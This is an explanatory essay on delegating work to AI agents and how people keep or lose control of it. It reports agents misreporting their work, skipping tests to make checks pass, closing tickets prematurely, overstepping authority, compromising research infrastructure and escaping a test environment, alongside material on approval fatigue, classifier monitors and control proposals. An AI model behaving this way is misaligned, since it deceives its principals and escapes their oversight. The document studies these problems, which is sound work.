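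The Chess.com post dates the end of this advantage to the mid-2010s, when human choices were "just adding noise". People could contribute for longer in correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think about a move. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), written after Edwards had won the 32nd world championship, describes how he used to beat opponents who had similar programs. In one game, programs of the time favoured a line that kept an extra pawn. Edwards knew it led to an ending nobody could win, because the opponent could block the dark squares. He instead played a rook move that led to a different ending, and won.

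Edwards knew a particular kind of position that his chess program misjudged, and he could work out by hand what it had missed. He didn't have to be better than the program at chess, or even at most endings, to do this. A weaker partner can pass the test in the example of the 100 questions the same way, by overruling the AI only where they have a specific reason to expect an error.

New programs based on neural networks then removed most of these weaknesses. Edwards took his title with just two wins, one because of an opponent's clerical error. In the next final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, 17 players drew 126 of their 136 games. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) explains that the other ten were wins only because one player, a former champion, had died. Ten people shared the title. The organisers couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to enter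 the following final, so it began with 15.

Draws alone don't prove that the players added nothing. Two very strong opponents will usually draw at chess, so a small improvement in play may never change a result. In most work, such as designing a drug or a bridge, a small improvement still makes the result better.

In 2018 the writer Gwern argued that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because people would soon be only a liability. avturchin (2018) shared the claim on the forum LessWrong in *Gwern about centaurs*, and a reader there objected to generalising from games with limited options and complete information. Even in chess, how long the combination stayed useful depends on the type of game. It lasted about ten years counting from the first freestyle tournaments to the mid-2010s, but in 2017, almost twenty years after Kasparov's first experiment,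 Edwards was still finding moves that programs had missed.

### Students who let the AI reason

In open-ended work, it is less clear whether taking part gives better results than handing the task over. In *Unpacking Interaction Profiles and Strategies in Human-AI Collaborative Problem Solving* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), students from universities in Beijing had 45 minutes to work on a problem with four AI agents, each playing a fellow student with a different personality. One problem was to propose ways of dealing with safety risks from advanced AI. Experts then rated the students' written answers.

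The researchers sorted 173 students into three groups by what they had said to the agents. The 78 in the first group mostly delegated the reasoning. They asked the AI to explain or justify something in 40% of their contributions and gave reasons of their own in only 6%. The 55 in the second group interpreted the problem together with the AI. They gave reasons in 28% of their contributions and built on the agents' ideas. The other 40 mainly asked the AI to expand on ideas.

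Students who delegated the reasoning scored about half a standard deviation higher than those who interpreted jointly, but reported doing less to plan and monitor their own work. The third group fell between the two on both measures, though its differences from them could be due to chance.

Hao and colleagues attribute the gap in scores mainly to how the students worked, because the groups had similar knowledge and attitudes to AI beforehand. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. The researchers didn't assign students to a way of working, so more able students may have chosen to delegate, and the groups weren't sharply separated. The study also has no score for the AI agents alone, so we don't know whether either group improved on what the agents would have written by themselves.

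Working closely with AI may also hurt the later stages of a project. Kozminski University's *When working closely with AI backfires* describes a study in which people who collaborated too closely with AI became worse at choosing the right ideas and putting them into practice.

### What accuracy scores leave out

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the goal. A photograph of a bird has one right label, and neither the person nor the AI has to decide whether birds are worth labelling. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) separates carrying out a task from governing it, which includes setting the goal, choosing the criteria and deciding when to stop. A person can have an AI carry out the whole task and still govern it. An AI can also gain influence over the goal by framing the problem, without taking on a larger share of the work. The translator from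 earlier, for example, might prefer a cautious tax return to one that saves the most money, and an accountant who never asks could file an accurate return that the translator wouldn't have chosen.

The person and the AI also had the same information in the photograph and hotel review tasks. In real work, the principal often knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and its user knows a decisive fact in four of the other ten. Overruling the AI only in those four raises the score to 94, even if the user knows little about the subject. People don't always know which facts matter, so they can't always put them in the instructions before handing the task over. The translator mentioned expecting a higher income next year only because the accountant had explained the choice about the computer. This is a strong reason to talk to a more capable agent during the work,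 even if the principal leaves the technical decisions to it.

A score for one finished task doesn't measure what the person learned from it. Working together may be worth a lower score if it makes the person a better judge of the next task. People who always hand a task over may lose the ability to do it themselves. The 2026 update acknowledges that its results don't show how collaboration affects learning or skill over time.

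Someone also has to answer for the result. Cowell (2026), in *Knowing What You Handed Over*, argues that people who work with AI should be able to say afterwards which parts were theirs and which came from the AI. If something is wrong, they can then look for the fault in the right place instead of discarding everything. The parts can be harder to tell apart after collaboration than after offloading. When the accountant prepares the whole return, everybody knows the reasoning is the accountant's, but after an afternoon of joint decisions the translator may remember some of the accountant's ideas as their own.

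## How do people lose control of work they have delegated?

People lose control of a delegated task when the work takes a course they would not have chosen and they don't find out or can't correct it in time. For example, a translator who can't tell which decisions on a tax return were the accountant's will have trouble changing them. Losing control of one task is much less serious than people in general losing control of AI, which would mean that nobody could stop or redirect AI systems. People lose control of single tasks every day, usually with little harm, as when an agent asked to fix one file also changes the file next to it. But these losses could add up to the larger one if people gradually give up the knowledge and staff they would need to take the work back.

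### How much people delegate now

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures on how its own researchers use agents. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents were still far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models.

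These figures are estimates. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks would probably also be the hardest for the person who delegated them to judge.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, or nearly 25 hours per researcher per day. Someone who spent two hours a day reviewing it would have less than five minutes for each hour of agent work. Fortune (2026) reported that a few people were comfortable with many agents while most used them sparingly, so many researchers have less to review than this average suggests.

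Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code by default asked programmers for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. By August they were approving 97%, according to *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

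An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. When Claude Code submitted a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, so they seem to use their judgement on larger decisions. But many had stopped seeing the smaller requests. About 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

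### Choices that the instructions leave open

A request to fix a program doesn't usually say which files the agent may change, how much computing time it may use, or when it should stop and ask. The agent has to settle these questions, and the user may not like the result. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what users complain about when this happens. They collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They listed the kinds of failure described in 120 posts, used a language model to look for kinds they had missed, and then had it sort the whole collection.

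The paper counts only complaints about how an agent did its work and excludes cases where the agent wasn't good enough at the task. This leaves 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which the paper sorts into 23 categories and seven groups.

| Group of failures | Share of reports | A user's example |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping too early | 29.0% | An agent called a language model for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have done |
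| Ignoring instructions or departing from the expected plan | 26.8% | An agent kept proposing a new email service when one already existed |
| Giving a false account of its work, tools or surroundings | 17.3% | An agent said it had no way to send email, although it was connected to Gmail |
| Overstepping its authority, or asking when it should have proceeded | 15.7% | An agent that was supposed to give advice began rewriting the text |
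| Overconfidence, flattery or giving in to the user | 6.8% | An agent confidently returned wrong answers |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | An agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Passing a check while missing its point | 1.9% | An agent told to make failing tests pass marked them to be skipped |

The shares describe complaints, mostly from programmers, so they don't measure how often failures happen. The complaints leave out failures that people never noticed, and the language model found only about two-thirds of the failures in a sample that two researchers labelled by hand.

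In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues described the 23 categories of failure to 73 experienced users, presenting each category to between 14 and 17 of them. The share of users who had experienced a failure was unrelated to its share of the Reddit complaints. For example, 15 of 17 users had seen an agent give in to a user despite contrary evidence, a failure that makes up only 1.4% of the complaints.

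More careful instructions can prevent some of these failures, and agents may be getting better at following them. Over the 18 months, complaints about ignored instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of the total. But principals can't give instructions about choices they don't know exist, so even an agent that follows instructions perfectly will make those choices for them.

Even when the principal makes the choice, the agent can have most of the influence over it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the favoured options can't have been better on average than the others.

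Such work often has several reasonable answers, so following the agent isn't necessarily a mistake. But analysts should use their own experience and values to choose among those answers, and here the agent largely determined the choice. Fifty analysts are too few to estimate the percentage precisely, though an effect this large is unlikely to be chance.

### Reviewers who stop noticing

Approving a series of harmless requests seems to prepare people badly for a dangerous one. 华尔街见闻 describes an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research supplier, recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do programming tasks. Midway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

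Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. The classifier stopped 937 of them (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had let through, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped only to 89.6%. This fits the earlier evidence that a weaker partner adds little by checking a stronger one's answers, although here both were checking a third party.

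The testers also became less likely to stop dangerous commands as a session went on. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after more than 50 requests, while the classifier's performance didn't change. So a product that asks for approval more often may get less scrutiny for each action. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms that are constant and often false. They also point out that managers can supervise only a limited number of workers well, and that nobody yet knows how many agents one expert can reliably oversee.

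The testers may have been less careful than on their own computers, since they were working in an environment built for the experiment. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its security systems had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept approving actions by hand may have had riskier work.

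Anthropic used these results to justify starting new sessions in auto mode on several of its plans from 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Auto mode is probably safer than approval by a tired user, but the classifier still let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through. It also moves the user further from the work, because the user now depends on one AI system to supervise another and cannot easily tell how well it does so.

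### Success that the agent only reports

People who don't watch the work have to rely on the agent's account of it. In about 10% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent reported doing something it had not done. One user learned only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after saying it had changed them all. Schwartz found the same problem in Claude's "verification" documents.

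An agent can also report something true and still mislead. One company measured a customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved requests, and found that the agent was marking requests as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Anyone reading the monthly figures would have seen an improvement. The skipped tests in the table are similar, because a report that no tests failed is true even if every test was skipped.

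Only four of the 17 users who were asked about such shortcuts said they had ever experienced one. This is weak evidence that the shortcuts are rare, because they look like success. Across all 23 categories, the failures that people rated as most serious tended to be those they thought hardest to notice. The correlation between the rankings for seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. For example, people rated agents bypassing a security control or taking drastic steps without asking as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions about short written scenarios, and people may consider a failure serious partly because it would be hard to notice.

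Users who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than those who hadn't, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to deal with it. But the study recruited people who use agents often, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience.

One participant routinely read the record of file changes "rather than trusting the agent's summary". This works well for programmers, whose tools list every changed line. It would help the translator much less, because understanding even a complete record of how the accountant treated each receipt would require an accountant's knowledge.

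### Agents that delegate to other agents

Agents increasingly pass parts of a job on to other agents, and they may not pass on its purpose. Suppose the translator asks the accountant for a cautious tax return, and the accountant asks a junior colleague to find every expense that could count as deductible. The junior does this thoroughly and includes several doubtful items. The accountant, who asked for a complete list, copies it into the return. Both have done competent work, but the accountant never told the junior that the translator wanted a cautious return.

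The more often work changes hands, the more likely it is that the principal's purpose will be lost. If each handover independently had a 95% chance of preserving that purpose, it would have about a 77% chance of surviving five handovers and about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

Tomašev and colleagues trace part of the problem to what management theorists call a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Current AI agents tend to do whatever they are told unless the request breaks a clear rule. An agent given a harmless-looking fragment of a job may be unable to tell that the whole job is harmful or isn't what the user wanted. In the tests reported in *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026), four of six AI models carried out more of the harmful requests when one copy could pass the work to another than when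 a single copy received the request. However, the researchers had also put the first copy under pressure to deliver.

False reports can travel along the same chain. Tomašev and colleagues note that A2A, Google's protocol for exchanging tasks between agents, lets an agent mark a task as complete without supplying proof. The next agent then builds on the result. When the user sees the finished work, they may not know that the agent that made the false report was ever involved.

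### Skills that fade

People can also lose control of delegated work because they get worse at doing it themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work, and people remain responsible for stepping in when something unusual happens. These are the hardest moments, but people who no longer do the routine work have less practice and a poorer sense of what the system is doing.

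Some of the most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Given the sample sizes, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

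The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may explain some or all of the difference. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered their old detection rate after a few weeks without the system. And a doctor who does worse alone may still do better with AI than they did before it arrived. The loss matters if the system fails, or if the doctor has to judge whether the system is right.

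A separate problem is that beginners may never learn the work, which supervisors of PhD students already fear. Experienced staff who delegate small, repetitive tasks may keep their own skills for years, but their successors will have had less of the practice they need to supervise agents.

### When nobody can take the work back

A principal who notices a problem can still regain control if somebody can take over the work. OpenAI's September report shows how that ability can shrink without anyone deciding to give it up. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions to work on other improvements. This was a sensible use of its time, and the people who knew how to troubleshoot were still at the company, though they may not be in a few years.

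In 2026, agents under test at several AI companies got into real outside systems. OpenAI could still stop its agents when it needed to. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI could do this because it had engineers who understood the systems well enough to rebuild them, and because it could tolerate the delay.

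If many organisations lost that ability together, humanity could start to lose control of AI. A firm that has no bookkeepers left can hire some, as long as other firms still train them. If every firm has handed its bookkeeping to AI, there is nobody to hire, and training new people takes years and needs teachers who know the work. Switching the systems off would still be physically possible, but it would do more harm with each field that people had forgotten how to run. At some point governments and companies might tolerate AI behaviour that they would have refused to accept earlier.

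Tomašev and colleagues warn that if most agents rely on a few underlying models, one flaw can cause failures in many places at once, which could make the losses add up faster. Competition could also speed up the losses by preventing anyone from slowing down, as in Christiano's story of the child king whose neighbour has smarter advisers. For example, a firm that keeps people trained for work that agents do more cheaply has higher costs than its rivals.

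None of this makes a general loss of control inevitable, and there is little evidence on how far it has gone. Control could also be lost while most people can still do their own jobs, if a single very capable system hides its aims and escapes control.

### Ways of keeping control

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose remedies for most of these problems. The first is to divide a job until every part has its own check, such as an automated test, and to agree on the check before work begins. If a part is too subjective or too costly to verify, the delegating agent should divide it further. This would expose many false reports of success. But some work can't be divided this way, and parts that each pass their own test can still add up to something the principal didn't want. The translator, for example, wanted the return as a whole to be cautious, which tests of individual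 lines would not check.

The paper proposes giving an agent only the permissions that its part of the job requires. An agent that needs to read one folder could read that folder and nothing else, and could pass on no more than that access to any agent it engaged. Standing permission would be enough for routine work that is easy to undo. For anything riskier, an agent would have access only for as long as the task lasted, with a person's approval where appropriate, and would lose it automatically if it behaved suspiciously.

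For long chains, each agent would verify the work of the agent it had engaged and send a signed report back up the chain. The user would then have to trust only that the nearest agent was good at checking. At certain points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. (Whether an AI agent can be liable for anything is a separate legal question.)

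Tomašev and colleagues also propose making some actions harder to approve. Routine actions would go through without interrupting anyone, but when the stakes or the uncertainty were high, the reviewer would have to write down a reason for approving. That seems a better use of attention than dozens of identical requests, and it fits the finding that users reject plans far more often than single commands. Mittal and colleagues suggest showing users a preview of the whole job before the agent starts, and screenshots or a replay afterwards to compare with the agent's own account.

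To preserve skills, a system could occasionally assign people work that an agent could do more cheaply, and give junior staff tasks just beyond what they can already do. These measures cost money, as do most of the others. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in a competitive market to skip expensive checks unless rules require them, so they want compulsory minimum checks for things like financial transactions and health data. Their proposed framework draws on research about human organisations, but they don't test it in the paper.

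For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), the research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 people in the natural, applied and social sciences about what they would want from AI agents. They raised many of the same concerns, but many were glad to have agents process large datasets, write code, document procedures and handle repetitive administration, which would leave more time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas.

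The scientists were less willing to delegate checking. Several compared AI-generated answers with the original publications rather than trust the summaries. They worried about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. A scientist may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it used the requested method and which files it opened. A final answer doesn't show these things, even when it is correct. Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how to evaluate them.

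Some researchers wanted to keep part of the work for its own sake. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach to future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing. The 17 researchers came from a network Ai2 had built through an earlier survey, so they may think about AI more than most scientists do. What they say they want may also differ from what they do under a deadline.

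### When losing control does little harm

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the more control a user gives an agent, the greater the risks to people. This is plausible as a general tendency, but the extra risk is tiny for much everyday delegation. Someone who lets an agent sort copies of their holiday photographs gives up control of every decision but loses nothing if the result is bad. Mollick likewise risked little by letting a coding agent build his book's website.

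Such tasks are harmless partly because their effects are easy to undo. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. The same agent could do either, so the danger depends on what its actions can affect as well as on how much freedom it has. A principal can often make a task reversible by letting the agent work on a copy, or by leaving the last step, such as pressing "send", to a person.

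Being able to undo the work helps only if the principal notices in time that something is wrong. A taxpayer can usually correct a filed return, but the translator won't do so without learning of the mistake. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, one participant's agent had changed more than it was asked to. The participant listed the changes, discarded all of them and made the small fix by hand, then rated the failure as only slightly serious. A user who couldn't program could have discarded the changes just as easily, but might not have seen any reason to, and would have had to ask an agent to make the fix.

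The argument that delegation is harmless is also weaker for skills, because people lose them gradually over many tasks. A doctor who uses AI for one colonoscopy is no worse at the next one, so a hospital that considered each examination separately might approve the AI every time. It might then discover only when the AI failed that its doctors were out of practice.

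## Is a highly capable system still a tool, and who answers for its work?

A system that marks suspicious growths during a colonoscopy is easy to think of as a tool, because the doctor decides what to do about each mark. The word fits less well when an agent spends nine hours on a program and its user sees only the result. The label matters because people don't usually ask what a tool is trying to do, and they don't hold it responsible for bad work.

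Calling something a tool implies that, like a hammer, it has no aims of its own, its user chooses the steps, its failures are the fault of its user or maker, and it does nothing once the user puts it down.

Current AI agents decide any steps that the user's instructions leave open. A language model computes nothing between requests, but an agent can keep working on a company's servers, perhaps with access to the user's email, after the user closes their laptop and goes to bed. An oven left on by mistake also keeps working, but it keeps doing the same thing.

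It is harder to say whether an AI system has aims of its own, and who is at fault when it fails.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a charity called the Singularity Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute expected people to one day build an AI far more intelligent than themselves, which would pursue its goal so effectively that nobody could stop it. The institute therefore wanted to work out which goals would be safe. Karnofsky objected that such an AI might not need a goal at all.

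His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does. It scores the possible routes, displays the best one, and lets the user change the settings or ignore the advice. It isn't trying to maximise anything, so it has no reason to trick the user into taking a particular road.

Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action. A tool instead summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely consequences and the alternatives that scored well. (Economists use "agent" more broadly, and would count Google Maps as one because it plans a route on someone's behalf.) Programmers can separate the calculating from the acting in nearly all existing software, so he thought people should expect to be able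 to run even a very capable AI as a tool.

One objection to Karnofsky's view was that a system might have to act to collect more data. He replied that a tool could explain what it needed and why, and that people could gradually drop reviews that proved unnecessary. Another objection was that developers in a race for power might choose to build agents. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to bother with the institute's safe goals either, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

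Separating calculation from action protects principals only as far as they can judge the plan. Beyond that point, whoever drew up the plan holds the real authority. This weakness is easy to miss with Google Maps, because most drivers can tell a reasonable route from a silly one. But suppose the translator's accountant were a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It would calculate the tax return that left the translator with the most money, explain it, and wait. The translator couldn't judge the explanation and would probably sign. The explanation could also mislead without any intention to deceive. As the researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out, a summary may leave out a drawback that people would care about.

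### Why people turn tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen cites Armstrong's point but argues that people will replace tools with agents anyway. One reason is economic. As a machine gets faster at its part of a job, the person's part takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an AI takes an hour to draw up a plan and a person takes another hour to review it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the whole job still takes just over an hour, which is less than twice as fast. A trading firm that kept such a reviewer would lose to one that didn't. Users also tend to want the outcome more than the advice. Drivers, for example, use directions to reach a destination, and a self-driving car would take them there itself.

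Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to look at, how long to work on a problem and when to run an experiment should find better answers than one that has to take what it is given. It should also never do worse, since an agent can always decline to act and just answer the question. (This assumes that it has learned when acting doesn't help.)

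Even Google Maps is less passive than it looks, because so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic it describes. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent. If a user asks for the best plan using the available resources, the AI is one of those resources, and the best plan may be to let it carry everything out.

The economic argument has held up well. Karnofsky was right that developers can build a tool mode, and Claude Code has one, in which it submits a plan and waits for approval. But most users chose to see fewer of its smaller permission requests, and Anthropic then turned those off by default on several subscription plans.

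The argument about intelligence is harder to judge. Language models acquire much of their knowledge by predicting text, which involves no action in the world. But Gwern notes that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model trained this way, could already imitate an agent well. Connecting such a model to a program that carries out its suggestions creates an agent. Whether a model is a tool in Karnofsky's sense therefore depends on how people set it up, and they can change the setup quickly.

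### Does an AI system want anything?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that advanced AI was more likely to arrive as a growing collection of services than as the single mind with a goal that researchers pictured. Agents would be one kind of product among many. A translation service could become better than any human translator without having any goal beyond translation. Another service could develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own progress without any one system rewriting itself.

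Drexler didn't claim that this would make AI safe, and his report warns that the services could help people build dangerous agents and empower bad actors. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the ideas with Drexler, called them important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but doubted many of his conclusions. Companies now sell AI largely as a service, although the same general model may translate a letter, write a program and advise on tax.

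In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler argues that a capable system need not have aims of its own. Evolution selects organisms that stay alive long enough to reproduce, so every surviving species has a drive to preserve itself. Training selects a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for how well they perform a task, and the model's continued existence doesn't affect the score. Drexler thinks the default result is "responsive agency", in which the system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role and otherwise pursues nothing. He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which breeders selected for being useful and pleasing to people. He worries most that AI may become very good at giving people what they seem to want, at the expense of their judgement and independence.

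*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. It argues that training AI systems to be more effective also makes them more driven, whatever their engineers would prefer. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. Another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. By contrast, *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, accepts that an AI determined to destroy humanity could do so, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

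The o1 and CAPTCHA examples don't settle the matter. In each case the model pursued a task people had set, by a route nobody had chosen. This refutes the idea that the user chooses the steps, but it doesn't show that the model had an aim of its own, which it would pursue without any such task or against it. Drexler's argument isn't decisive either, because it concerns what happens by default and he allows for exceptions. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people seeking power and trying to survive, and they can reproduce those patterns. Reinforcement learning and commercial pressure can also produce systems that pursue goals persistently. Companies now train agents to complete long tasks and compete to sell them, so these exceptions may cover a good deal of current practice.

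A principal who can't follow the work may suffer the same harm whether the system pursues its own goals or only those it was given. In Russell's story, the machine's only goal is to fix the oceans, as its users asked, but it still uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Drexler proposes to organise AI the way large organisations organise people. Some models would draft alternative plans and others would criticise them. People would then choose a plan, and further models would carry it out with limited authority and resources while others monitored the results. This would keep any one system from controlling a whole project. The arrangement still relies on people to choose among plans they may not understand, although the criticism would give them more information to judge by than the translator has.

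### Between a tool and an autonomous system

In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo give two reasons why a very general AI is not a tool. First, a tool has a fixed set of built-in uses, like the buttons in a program, while a person can ask a general system for almost anything in ordinary language. Second, nobody can direct every action of a system that runs a company for months, so it has to make decisions as circumstances change.

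They propose that developers build AI delegates rather than fully autonomous systems, which would pursue goals acquired in training whether or not people kept a veto. A delegate makes its own decisions within an assigned task and has no goals outside it. It should never do something its principal has explicitly forbidden, even if it believes it understands the principal's interests better. But it may refuse an instruction to do something illegal or unethical.

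Tallinn and Ngo accept that this has drawbacks. A delegate would pass up chances to help outside its task, and would not actively stop its user from making a series of bad choices. An AI accountant would prepare the translator's return but do nothing about their pension, even if it badly needed attention. People would also have to keep monitoring the delegate, which limits how much freedom they can safely give it.

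*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and says this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adapt. They also argue that people can keep control through audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs, without having to approve each action.

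Models have improved very quickly since then, but this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, which is mainly about how fast people put AI to use. Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, supports their view that approving actions one by one is a poor form of control. The harder question for them is whether people can design good audits and shut-offs for work they don't understand.

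The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is much more worried about agents. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and take no actions. It would build explanations of the world from data and answer questions with probabilities that reflect how uncertain it is. People could use it for research, or to estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. The second use partly avoids Gwern's economic objection, because the Scientist AI would supervise agents rather than compete with them. People relying on it would still have to trust its estimates, and would need a way to test them.

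### What developers ask of their models

Developers have moved away from the tool view in how they instruct their models. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version in October 2026, OpenAI says that following specific instructions is no longer enough. It wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to what people intend and open to their oversight.

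According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

The new version of the Model Spec, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), treats both literal obedience and too much initiative as failures. A model that only follows instructions literally is least useful in cases people didn't anticipate, which is where they most need its abilities. But a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. If a user asks it to send an angry email, it can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its guess about their later feelings as a decision they have already made. Similarly, if the translator wanted to claim a doubtful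 deduction, the model could explain the risk but shouldn't quietly leave the deduction out.

OpenAI also wants its models to support attempts to correct or shut them down, and not to get around a prohibition by delegating to something else. It wants them to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if a task looks like a simulation. This rule seems sensible, given that agents under test have got into real systems. Mowshowitz approves of much of this but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so don't show a model what to do in hard cases, where its judgement matters.

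Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies even more on judgement, because Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values to imposing strict rules. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but Anthropic asks it not to undermine human oversight. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's principles of action. Both companies describe something close to Tallinn and Ngo's delegate. A manufacturer would have no reason to write either document for a drill. But the documents state what the companies want, and a model may not behave accordingly.

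### Why an AI agent can't be an author

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that such agents can't be authors of scientific papers, even if they use judgement, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. Pennock doesn't consider them "scientists" either. The human scientists who use them have to supervise them carefully, disclose what they did, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

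This argument doesn't depend on how much the agent did, so better agents won't weaken it. Schwartz took the same position about his physics paper, but he could find Claude's errors. Gowers needed Rajagopal to check his model's second proof, so he could not have supervised that work alone in Pennock's sense.

Scientists can disclose an agent's work and be accountable for it without understanding it, just as the translator is legally responsible for a tax return that only the accountant understands. They can still choose agents with a good record, ask for independent checks, and withdraw a paper that turns out to be wrong, but they can't honestly claim to have supervised the reasoning.

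### Getting a machine to cheat without asking

Holding the user responsible is simplest when the user's instructions show what they wanted. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when instructions can be vague. In their first study, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six always paid best. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

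| How participants reported | What they had to do to cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Enter a number higher than the roll | About 95% |
| Through a program that followed their rules | Write a false rule, such as reporting a six for every one | About 75% |
| Through a program that learned from examples | Choose a set of examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
| Through a program with a goal | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

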